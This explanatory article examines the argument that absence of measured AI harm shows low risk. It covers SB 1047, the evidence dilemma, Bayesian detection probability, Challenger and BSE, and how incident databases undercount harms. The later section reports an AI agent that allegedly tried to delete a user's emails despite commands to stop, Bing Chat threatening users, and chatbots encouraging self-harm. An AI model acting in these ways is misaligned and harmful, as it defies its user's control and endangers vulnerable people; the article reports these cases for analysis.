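# Absence of measured harm as evidence of safety in debates about AI risk

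## What does the argument from no measured harm claim, and who makes it?

In debates about regulating artificial intelligence, the argument from no measured harm is that since nobody has measured a certain kind of harm, the risk is low or no action is needed yet. The feared harms include AI models helping someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or sway an election. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

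Opponents of new AI rules in the United States have often used the argument since 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Members of Congress, trade groups and investors objected that there was little or no evidence of such harm, and the governor vetoed the bill.

### The steps of the argument

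Few of the people who use the argument spell it out. For some harm H, a full version runs like this:

1. If AI were causing H on a scale that matters, or were close to causing it, somebody would probably have measured some of it by now.
2. Nobody has measured any.
3. So the risk of H is low.
4. New restrictions on AI have costs, and developers and users start paying them at once.
5. A government should impose those costs only to reduce a risk large enough to justify them.
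6. So the government should not restrict AI on account of H yet.

In lines 1 to 3, the argument moves from the absence of measured harm to low risk. In lines 4 to 6, it moves from low risk to the conclusion that we should not act. Either step can be wrong even if the other is right. For example, someone may agree that an AI-assisted pandemic is unlikely and still want a cheap testing rule, because the harm would be so large. It is also possible to think the risk is high but oppose a particular bill because it would not work.

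A shorter version leaves out line 3. People who make it say that nobody knows how large the risk is, without claiming that it is low, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors gave a careful form of this argument in 2024. If policymakers want "highly committal policy", they wrote, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". That leaves room for lighter measures based on weaker evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote the passage in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and reply that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to gather.

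### Four things "no evidence of harm" can mean

Line 2 is less simple than it looks, because people use the phrase "no evidence of harm" for four different claims.

The boldest version of the argument is that no harm has occurred. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of industry groups and think tanks called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and said there were "no real-world examples of third parties misusing foundation models" (large general-purpose models) to cause mass casualties. This claim is fairly reliable, since people notice mass deaths, but it does not cover failed attempts or undiscovered preparations.

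A weaker claim is that nobody recorded any harm. The strength of this evidence depends on who was keeping records. If a screening program rejects someone's application for a flat, that person may never learn that software made the decision, and so never complain.

The third claim is that a study looked for an effect and found no statistically significant one, meaning none that the researchers could confidently tell apart from chance. Researchers call this a null result. The effect may be absent, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

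Finally, a model may have failed a capability evaluation, which tests whether it can do something dangerous. This finding is about the model's abilities and involves no victims or incidents. NetChoice's letter relied on a related claim when it quoted an academic finding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. Such findings go out of date quickly. Eighteen months later, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded gold-medal performance by leading systems on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. That result does not refute the finding NetChoice quoted, but it shows that a limit on one year's models reveals little about the next year's.

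### The fight over SB 1047

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August 2024. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of "mass casualties or harmful weapons created" by advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted these "hypothetical" risks with discrimination and misinformation, for which she saw "ample evidence".

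"Little scientific evidence" could mean that scientists looked and found little, or that few had looked. The same letter suggests the second reading, since Lofgren wrote that "we do not yet have the standardized evaluations necessary" for a developer to confirm that a system could cause critical harm. If nobody has a reliable test, a shortage of positive results is weak support for line 3. But Lofgren cited the missing tests to object that the bill would have tied companies to guidance that did not yet exist. That objection holds even if the risk is high.

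Lofgren also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify because their trained parameters are public. She predicted that developers would stop releasing such models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse, and she warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there. To show that this was "not entirely speculative", she cited one case, Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. She therefore accepted a forecast supported by one example as evidence of the law's drawbacks, a lower standard than she set for evidence of the harm.

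Eight California House Democrats, including Lofgren, made this case in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. They described the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, 2024). Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo then told the speaker of the state assembly that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law, in another letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published. The two did propose federal control of the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

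Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message makes at most part of the argument from no measured harm, although people often quote it as a plain example. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also used the phrase "demonstrable risks to public safety", which Lofgren had used in August. But he rejected the view that "there's no problem here to solve", and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

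Newsom's veto message objected mainly to how SB 1047 chose which models to cover. The bill singled out models by the cost and amount of computing used to make them. Newsom thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Someone who believed the risk was low would have little reason to worry about the models the bill left out. Lofgren still welcomed the veto, saying that any risk framework should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

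### Casado on marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, turned the objection into a general rule for AI policy that December. The rule is based on marginal risk, which usually means the risk that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. One way to gauge it is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other tools, such as internet search. If a would-be poisoner learns only what a search engine would have supplied, the chatbot's uplift is zero.

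Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, defines marginal risk more narrowly, as "a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology" that forces a fundamental change in policy. A model that made an old kind of fraud somewhat easier would carry marginal risk in the usual sense, but might not under Casado's definition, since existing law already covers fraud.

Casado would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems", and wrote that discussion of those risks still consisted largely of "research questions and hypotheticals". This is the short version of the argument, about burden of proof, but the essay also states that "AI appears to be tremendously safe". If the marginal risk is still a matter of hypotheticals, nobody is in a position to say that. Casado's examples are self-driving cars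 that outperform human drivers and computer systems that outperform doctors at diagnosis. These concern reliability in particular jobs and have no bearing on whether someone could misuse a general-purpose model to build a weapon.

### Discrimination and the dispute over state laws

Jacob Helberg, whom Casper and colleagues describe as a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, applied the argument to discrimination by AI systems. They quote him calling action on it "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist", and adding, "There really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination." The second remark is a weaker claim than the first, because a problem can exist without massive evidence of it, especially when its victims rarely see it.

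Helberg's example is the same harm that Lofgren had called well documented. Both wanted policy to follow the evidence, but they disagreed about what the evidence was. *Introducing the AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), an opinion piece in the conservative outlet Townhall, sided with Helberg. Its headline dismissed a House bill against algorithmic discrimination as "Solving Imaginary Problems With Terrible Solutions".

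By then the larger fight was over federal pre-emption, in which a law passed by Congress overrides state laws. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, argued for pre-emption before a House subcommittee in September 2025. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country. He argued that European-style rules treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of "some theoretical future crime", whereas states already have general laws to deal with "any real-world harms". He objects to rules that come before harm, but he would allow federal transparency requirements and give federal standards bodies oversight of frontier models.

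Thierer asked for strict cost-benefit analysis of any rule, and the claims in his testimony should meet the same standard. He testified that "the evidence shows" Europe's approach "devastated the European digital economy", and the supporting footnote cites two newspaper articles. Europe's technology sector is much smaller than America's, but regulation is only one possible reason. Isolating its effect would take the sort of study that sceptics ask for as evidence of harm from AI.

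President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws has a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press reported that the order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and warned that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results". The law had not yet taken effect, so the warning was a forecast of the harm it might cause.

The administration's later statements put more weight on the drawbacks of regulation. Fortune (2026) reported in January that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, equated calls for more safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance. In March, the White House released a national policy framework with seven priorities, including pre-emption. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) points out that the framework omitted algorithmic discrimination. The omission does not show whether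 the drafters thought such discrimination was rare.

States kept legislating anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In June two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed to override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In November *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, went well beyond "no action" by urging "light-touch" rules that would address "core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". Federal preemption was still unsettled in early December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that a Utah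 lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed about it on a panel.

### Why a reasonable person might make the argument

Many of the people who make this argument would lose money or influence under the rules they oppose. That is a reason to check their facts, but there is also a respectable motive for making it.

Rules impose a burden, and small firms often find it hardest to bear. A bad rule can also make the original problem worse. Casado's example is the demand for "backdoors" in encryption, which are deliberate weaknesses that let the police in and may also let criminals in.

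Past alarms about AI have also failed to come true when predicted, and Casado names two. Many people called OpenAI's language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release (the company released it in stages), but far stronger models have since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Commentators expected faked audio and video to skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado had not seen "a single meaningful example of that having happened". These are fair points, though Casado was writing six weeks after the vote. The essay also does not count the warnings that proved right, so the two failed predictions do not establish a track record.

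The best reason for demanding evidence of harm is probably that it guards against panic and gives both sides something to check. Anyone can describe a frightening future, and a government that doesn't ask for evidence has no way to choose which descriptions to act on. The most extreme risks don't even have a history to go on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI Snake Oil* that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" about the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI.

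### The evidence dilemma

Measuring harm takes time, and AI models change in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, they write, while evidence about the risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts".

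The first half of the dilemma is close to Lofgren's complaint about writing unfinished science into law. The six-line argument omits the second half, since it includes the downsides of acting (line 4) but not those of waiting. Bengio and colleagues do not say which downsides are larger, and their report recommends no particular policy.

In 2025, according to the same report, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had measured any such harm. The companies released the models anyway, with additional safeguards.

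## When is finding no harm evidence that there is none?

Line 1 of the six-line argument is a claim about detection probability, the chance that people would have noticed and recorded a harm by now if it had happened. The higher this probability, the more reassuring it is that they have reported nothing. We can quantify this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

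### How much silence should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is causing a certain harm, and a 90% chance that somebody would have reported the harm by now if it were real. Suppose also that nobody reports the harm unless it is real. Now imagine 200 countries in this position, 100 of which have the harm. People report it in 90 of those. Of the 110 countries with no report, 10 have the harm. The absence of a report therefore lowers the chance of harm in a country from 50% to 10 in 110, or about 9%.

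With a detection probability of 20%, harm goes undetected in 80 of the 100 harmed countries. The chance of harm in a country where none was detected is then 80 in 180, or about 44%, barely below the initial 50%.

If p is the starting probability of harm and d is the probability of detecting harm if it exists, finding no harm changes the probability of harm from p to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The table gives some examples.

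| Starting probability | After silence, if d is 20% | If d is 50% | If d is 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% |

Two people can agree that no harm has been found, and that it would probably have been detected if it existed, yet still disagree widely about whether it exists. If the chance of detection was 90%, someone who initially thought the harm 90% likely should still think it about as likely as not, while someone who started at 10% should now put it at about 1%. To narrow that gap, they would have to discuss the reasons for their initial estimates.

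Lofgren's phrase "little scientific evidence" left it unclear whether anyone had looked for any. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out the same ambiguity in a World Health Organization statement of April 2020, which said there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. If researchers had looked and found no protection, immunity was unlikely, but if nobody had looked, the statement gave no reason to expect immunity or to doubt it.

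### Null results from small studies

The usual reply to anyone who cites a clean record is that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In a paper with that title, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) made the fairly narrow complaint that researchers were running trials too small to detect a useful difference between treatments, finding none, and calling the trials "negative".

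By convention, a difference between two treatments is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold sets a study's rate of false alarms. A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

Altman and Bland describe a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject a chemical to close a bleeding vein. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100. Its power, or chance of detecting a worthwhile difference between the treatments, was 5%. A trial of two equally good treatments would also find a significant difference about 5% of the time, so the null result was equally likely whether the treatments were equally good or there was a worthwhile difference. Someone who thought a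 worthwhile difference was 50% likely before the trial should not have changed that estimate afterward. If the power had been 80%, a common target, a null result would have lowered the estimate to about 17%.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, which their confidence interval did not support. A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, and 95% intervals contain the true effect in about 95% of studies. In this trial the interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, so one treatment might have been curing an extra patient in every five. An interval from one point below zero to one point above would also have counted as a null result, but it would have justified the researchers' conclusion.

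It is also a mistake to judge whether an effect exists by counting null results. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients, of which only five had found a significant effect. When researchers combined all the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Most of the trials had been too small to show this individually, and doctors took a long time to recognise the value of the treatment. Counting the results of small studies can hide a real harm in the same way.

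### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, holds that absence of evidence is evidence of absence after all. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from a rule about beliefs. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the person's current belief in H. The right side is the average of the two beliefs they might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each is. In the example with 90% detection, there is a 45% chance of a report, which would raise the probability of harm to 100%, and a 55% chance of no report, which would lower it to 9%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as the starting probability. If a report would raise the probability, the absence of a report must lower it for the two sides to be equal.

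Yudkowsky criticises people who count every outcome in their own favour. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that accusers took either a wicked life or a good one as proof of a woman's guilt, since witches supposedly try to seem virtuous. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, called the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Yudkowsky answers that if a lack of sabotage is evidence of a secret plot, then sabotage would have to be evidence against one.

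Warren's reasoning is partly right, but its conclusion is wrong. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: no plot, a clumsy plot that would have been exposed by now, and a patient plot whose members would wait. Months without incident rule out the clumsy plot. The probability of the patient plot rises from 33% to 50%, so the worst case has become more likely, but the probability of any plot has fallen from 67% to 50%.

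The rule applies to both sides in debates about AI. Someone who would treat an AI-assisted attack as proof of the danger has to accept a year without one as at least slight reassurance. A sceptic who would dismiss any attack as an isolated case cannot count a year without one as evidence of safety.

Altman and Bland do not really disagree with Yudkowsky. By the rule from probability theory, finding no harm should make us think harm is less likely. Altman and Bland are concerned with how much less likely, and in a trial with 5% power the difference is roughly zero.

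In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober compared likelihoods to assess both the direction and the size of such evidence. This method compares how probable an observation would be under each of two hypotheses, and the ratio measures how strongly the observation favours one over the other. If there are no false alarms and d is the probability of detecting harm that exists, finding no harm favours "no harm" over "harm" by 1 to (1 − d). That is ten to one when d is 90%, and five to four when it is 20%. Sober applies the method to fossils. A missing intermediate form is some evidence that the animal never existed, but weak evidence, because few animals leave fossils and people find only some of those. He also discusses an old example about a fishing net. If the holes are too big to hold small fish, a catch without small fish is equally probable whether or not the lake has any, so it is no evidence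 either way.

### How thorough a search has to be

Logic textbooks traditionally call it a fallacy to argue that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, a move known as an argument from ignorance. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defended many everyday uses of it, but counted the Salem witchcraft trials among the abuses. If nobody has proved a fungicide harmful, that is a reasonable ground for presuming it safe when scientists have done experiments that could have revealed harm, but not otherwise. The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst still call such arguments fallacious, according to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002). They are right that the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, but this matters less to governments, which rarely have certainty.

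Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, sets two conditions for reasonably concluding that something is absent because no one has found it. The available knowledge on the question must be complete, and someone competent must have searched it thoroughly. A train timetable meets the first condition, so a traveller who reads it carefully and doesn't see Newry can conclude that the train does not stop there. The traveller could conclude very little from an old timetable or one with missing pages. For a possible health hazard, Cummings suggests asking how many people were exposed and for how long, how large the investigation was, and whether the investigators had the right expertise. The answers give a rough estimate, without a number, of how likely the investigation was to detect harm.

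Cummings applies the conditions to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which British vets discovered in 1986. The BSE Inquiry, a public investigation, reported in 2000 that for ten years the government had told people there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans. Diseases of this type take years to produce symptoms, so in the early months of the epidemic nobody would have been visibly ill even if many people had caught it. The detection probability was therefore close to zero.

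In August 1995, Altman and Bland listed BSE among subjects on which people kept saying there was no evidence of harm. They asked whether anyone could be comfortable that this meant little or no risk. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had contracted a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, probably from BSE. The BSE Inquiry (2000) later considered the link "clearly established".

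BSE is easy to pick out in hindsight. Altman and Bland's list also included pesticide residues in drinking water and electromagnetic fields as a possible cause of leukaemia, and a long list of worries will usually contain some that come to nothing. But the flaw in the early reassurance about BSE was visible at the time, because scientists knew the incubation period would be long.

### The rule of three

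Sometimes people can count the occasions on which a disaster could have happened but did not. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The surgeons Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to other surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations.

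The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no events in n trials, which is (1 − r)^n if the event has probability r in each trial. The upper limit is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%. For small r, this happens when n × r is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So a surgeon with 30 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 operations without a death, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

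A rate of 3/n is the highest one that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using 3/n as a cautious estimate can lead to large errors when people combine several such figures. If a machine with ten parts has run 300 times without any failure, the upper limit on the machine's failure rate is 1%. Each part has the same 1% limit, so adding the limits for the ten parts would wrongly give the machine a limit of 10%.

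*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts be "candid" rather than conservative, starting with everything already known about the risk and then updating on the record of no harm. An analyst who claims to know nothing must still choose a starting point, because there is more than one standard way to represent ignorance. After 30 operations without a death, two of these give expected death rates of 3.1% and 1.6%.

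The rule is hard to apply to the misuse of AI because nobody knows n, the number of trials. Only attempts by people who want to do serious harm count as trials, not the conversations in which millions of people ask chatbots for recipes or help with spreadsheets. There may have been thousands of such attempts or almost none, and the upper limit on the risk per attempt depends on that number.

### Clean years and rare disasters

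For rare disasters, each trial is often a year, and there are never many trials. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is either 0.1% or 5%, and the two are equally likely. The chance of three years without a disaster is 99.7% if the lower figure is right and 85.7% if the higher one is. After three such years, the probability that the lower figure is right rises from 50% to 99.7 / (99.7 + 85.7), or about 54%.

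After three years without a disaster, the estimated average yearly risk has fallen from 2.55% to about 2.4%. A rule that was justified before those three years is very likely still justified. It would take 59 years without a disaster to become 95% confident in the lower figure, assuming that a disaster would leave somebody alive to record it.

A single disaster would have a much larger effect. If one happened in the fourth year, the probability of the lower figure would drop from 54% to about 2%. This follows Yudkowsky's rule that a very likely small gain in confidence has to balance an unlikely large loss. Someone watching a rare hazard should therefore expect to feel slightly safer nearly every year, even if the higher figure is right.

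### The space shuttle before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

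The 24 clean flights could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right. The chance of so many in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who began with even odds between the two should have moved only to 56% in favour of the managers. By the rule of three, 24 clean flights cannot even rule out a loss rate of 1 in 10.

Even odds were too generous to the managers, because other evidence was available. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on Challenger. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether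 they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the seals in the booster rockets and eroded the rubber rings, which were not supposed to erode. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, whose design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

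A record can stay clean because people have changed what counts as a failure. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in the space shuttle's main engines, some people at NASA proposed counting only blades that had broken right through. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote.

Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the risk, so the divide wasn't simply between engineers who knew and managers who didn't. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300. By the time NASA retired the fleet in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was much closer to the more pessimistic engineers' estimates.

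Feynman's analysis also partly supports the argument from no measured harm. He wrote that if the risk is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights should produce troubles and near failures. Near misses are more common than disasters, so people are more likely to see one. A sceptic who can show that investigators looked hard for early signs of a harm and found none has a much stronger case than one who only observes that no catastrophe has happened.

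### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the next trial is like the earlier ones. On its last flight, Challenger took off in colder weather than any of the 24 shuttle flights before it, and cold stiffens rubber seals. The earlier flights therefore hadn't shown whether the seals would work at that temperature.

In 1987 researchers reported finding no evidence that scrapie, a sheep disease related to BSE, had ever passed to humans. They had 15 years of data from France and had reviewed the world literature, and Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, considers this a strong argument from ignorance. Scientists then used it extensively to assess the risk from BSE, mostly by analogy. It was good evidence that people did not catch scrapie, but much weaker evidence about BSE, which was a new disease in a different animal.

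With each new generation of AI models, some of what people learned from the old ones still applies: roughly how many people try to misuse AI, how hard it is to get dangerous materials, and how well the police do their work. What they learned about the old models' capabilities may not apply at all. If last year's models could not help design a weapon, there would have been no AI-designed weapons last year whatever the new model can do, so their absence is not evidence that the new model is safe.

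In the example of the two yearly risks, three clean years raised the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 54% only because the risk was the same in all three years. If developers release a very different model every year, each model has at most one clean year, which raises that probability to only 51%. By the same reasoning, an accident with an old model is weaker evidence against a new one if the developer has since fixed the cause.

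## Which AI harms would be noticed if they were happening?

Some kinds of AI harm are much more likely to be noticed than others. Before a harm appears in statistics, someone has to notice it, connect it to AI and report it. Someone else then has to count the reports and compare the total with how much people use AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar path with six stages, ending in a public database. If four in five harms got through each stage, only about a quarter would reach the database.

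### From harm to statistic

Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID), mostly from news reports. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 cases that the database added between May and July 2026, and several show how easily a harm can be left out of the record.

In February 2026 an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety work at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Near misses like this are useful early signs, but this one might never have made the news if it had happened to someone less prominent.

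Victims may not notice a harm at all. Another entry concerns an allegation that hiring tools from the company Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants. If that is true, an applicant with a low score would have seen only an ordinary rejection.

People may also notice a harm without connecting it to AI. In May 2023 a patient had a stroke during sinus surgery, and there is now an allegation that the AI-enabled navigation system contributed. Strokes have many possible causes, so a doctor might not suspect the software. The case entered the database three years later.

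Reports of harm can arrive late or appear in places that people compiling statistics don't check. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly because of a false lead from facial recognition, and the AIID added the case in 2026. Local media in Kosovo covered a series of AI-generated political videos that got little attention abroad, and the videos were added to the database after Atherton went back through that coverage.

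Finally, a count of incidents means little unless we know how much people were using AI. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But during 2024 alone, ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users to 300 million, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected. Total harm could therefore have risen while the risk per user fell. The comparison is even harder for fraud and cyberattacks, because criminals do not disclose how many people they targeted and their failed attempts go unreported.

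### Which harms are easiest to see

Mengesha and colleagues think a database is most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers and least likely to include slow, widely spread harms, especially in places with few journalists or lawyers to pursue them. The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of harm, starting with the easiest to notice. The ratings are rough judgements.

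| Kind of harm | Would people notice it? | Would they know AI was involved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack that kills many people | Almost certainly | Only if investigators find the evidence and publish it |
| Fatal robotaxi crash | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Fraud using a cloned voice | Usually, once the money is gone | Sometimes |
| Break-in to a computer network | Often, but perhaps months later | Rarely, unless an AI company finds it in its own records |
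| Biased scoring of loan or job applicants | Rarely, since each applicant sees one decision | Rarely |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Sometimes, if family or friends do | Usually, if they notice |
| Gradual change in a population's beliefs or skills | Hardly ever, without years of surveys | Hardly ever |

An attack can be noticed immediately while AI's possible role in it goes unrecorded for much longer. The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 was public knowledge the day it happened, but the allegation that ChatGPT had helped the attacker plan it entered the AI Incident Database more than a year later. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments sometimes suppress information about terrorism for national security reasons. NetChoice's statement that nobody had used these models to cause mass casualties was therefore only weak evidence that AI had played no part in the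 attacks that did occur.

For the harms at the other end of the table, an empty record is almost no evidence of safety. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". None of the cases includes a child's own account.

A harm that leaves no trace looks the same in a database as one that does not exist, so people who believe such harms are widespread need another kind of evidence. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run AI systems.

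### Who holds the data

AI companies can see their chatbots' conversations with users, and they mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell call this selective disclosure. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, an assistant launched in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Outsiders learned of the threats because users saw them, but Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Election researchers have a similar problem because social media platforms keep data to themselves. The evaluation group METR has seen safety evidence from Anthropic that the public has not.

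OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, an unusual disclosure from October 2025, reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the numbers at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

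OpenAI warned that small differences in method can greatly change estimates of something so rare. Suppose 1,500 out of every million users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake.

Even perfect figures would show only how common these signs are among users, not whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. People in crisis may turn to a chatbot because of the crisis, and a good reply may help them. To test whether ChatGPT causes distress, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or follow users over time. OpenAI's post reports neither. It is therefore wrong to say that ChatGPT harms a million people a week, or to treat the lack of a proven link as evidence that it harms hardly anyone.

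The disclosure did show how few cases reach the incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Only six of the twelve concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or stories about wider patterns.

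They then used OpenAI's percentages to estimate that 2.4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third.

The totals are probably too high because they rely on tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. Most of the conversations may also have ended without injury. But even if the 2024 estimate is a hundred times too high, there were 24,000 bad conversations that year, compared with two entries in the database.

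Casper and colleagues argue that AI research is biased in other ways too. Researchers tend to study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group of people, and to check that it has stopped. The same model may still associate the group with worse jobs or lower intelligence, which is harder to test. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study that found 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

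Casper and colleagues apply the point to the article by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors that asked for a "high evidentiary standard". The article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to AI companies, though it later added a general note that some affiliations were missing. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't weaken the article's argument.

### What incident databases count

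In 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and a similar monitor run by the OECD held 9,218. The counts differ mainly because people submit reports to the AIID and human editors check them, while the OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories. If two articles about the same event appear more than four days apart, the monitor may count them as two events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbot self-harm cases in 2025, they got 77 matches, of which three remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

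Neither total is a count of proven harms. The AIID accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event". The OECD also lists 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

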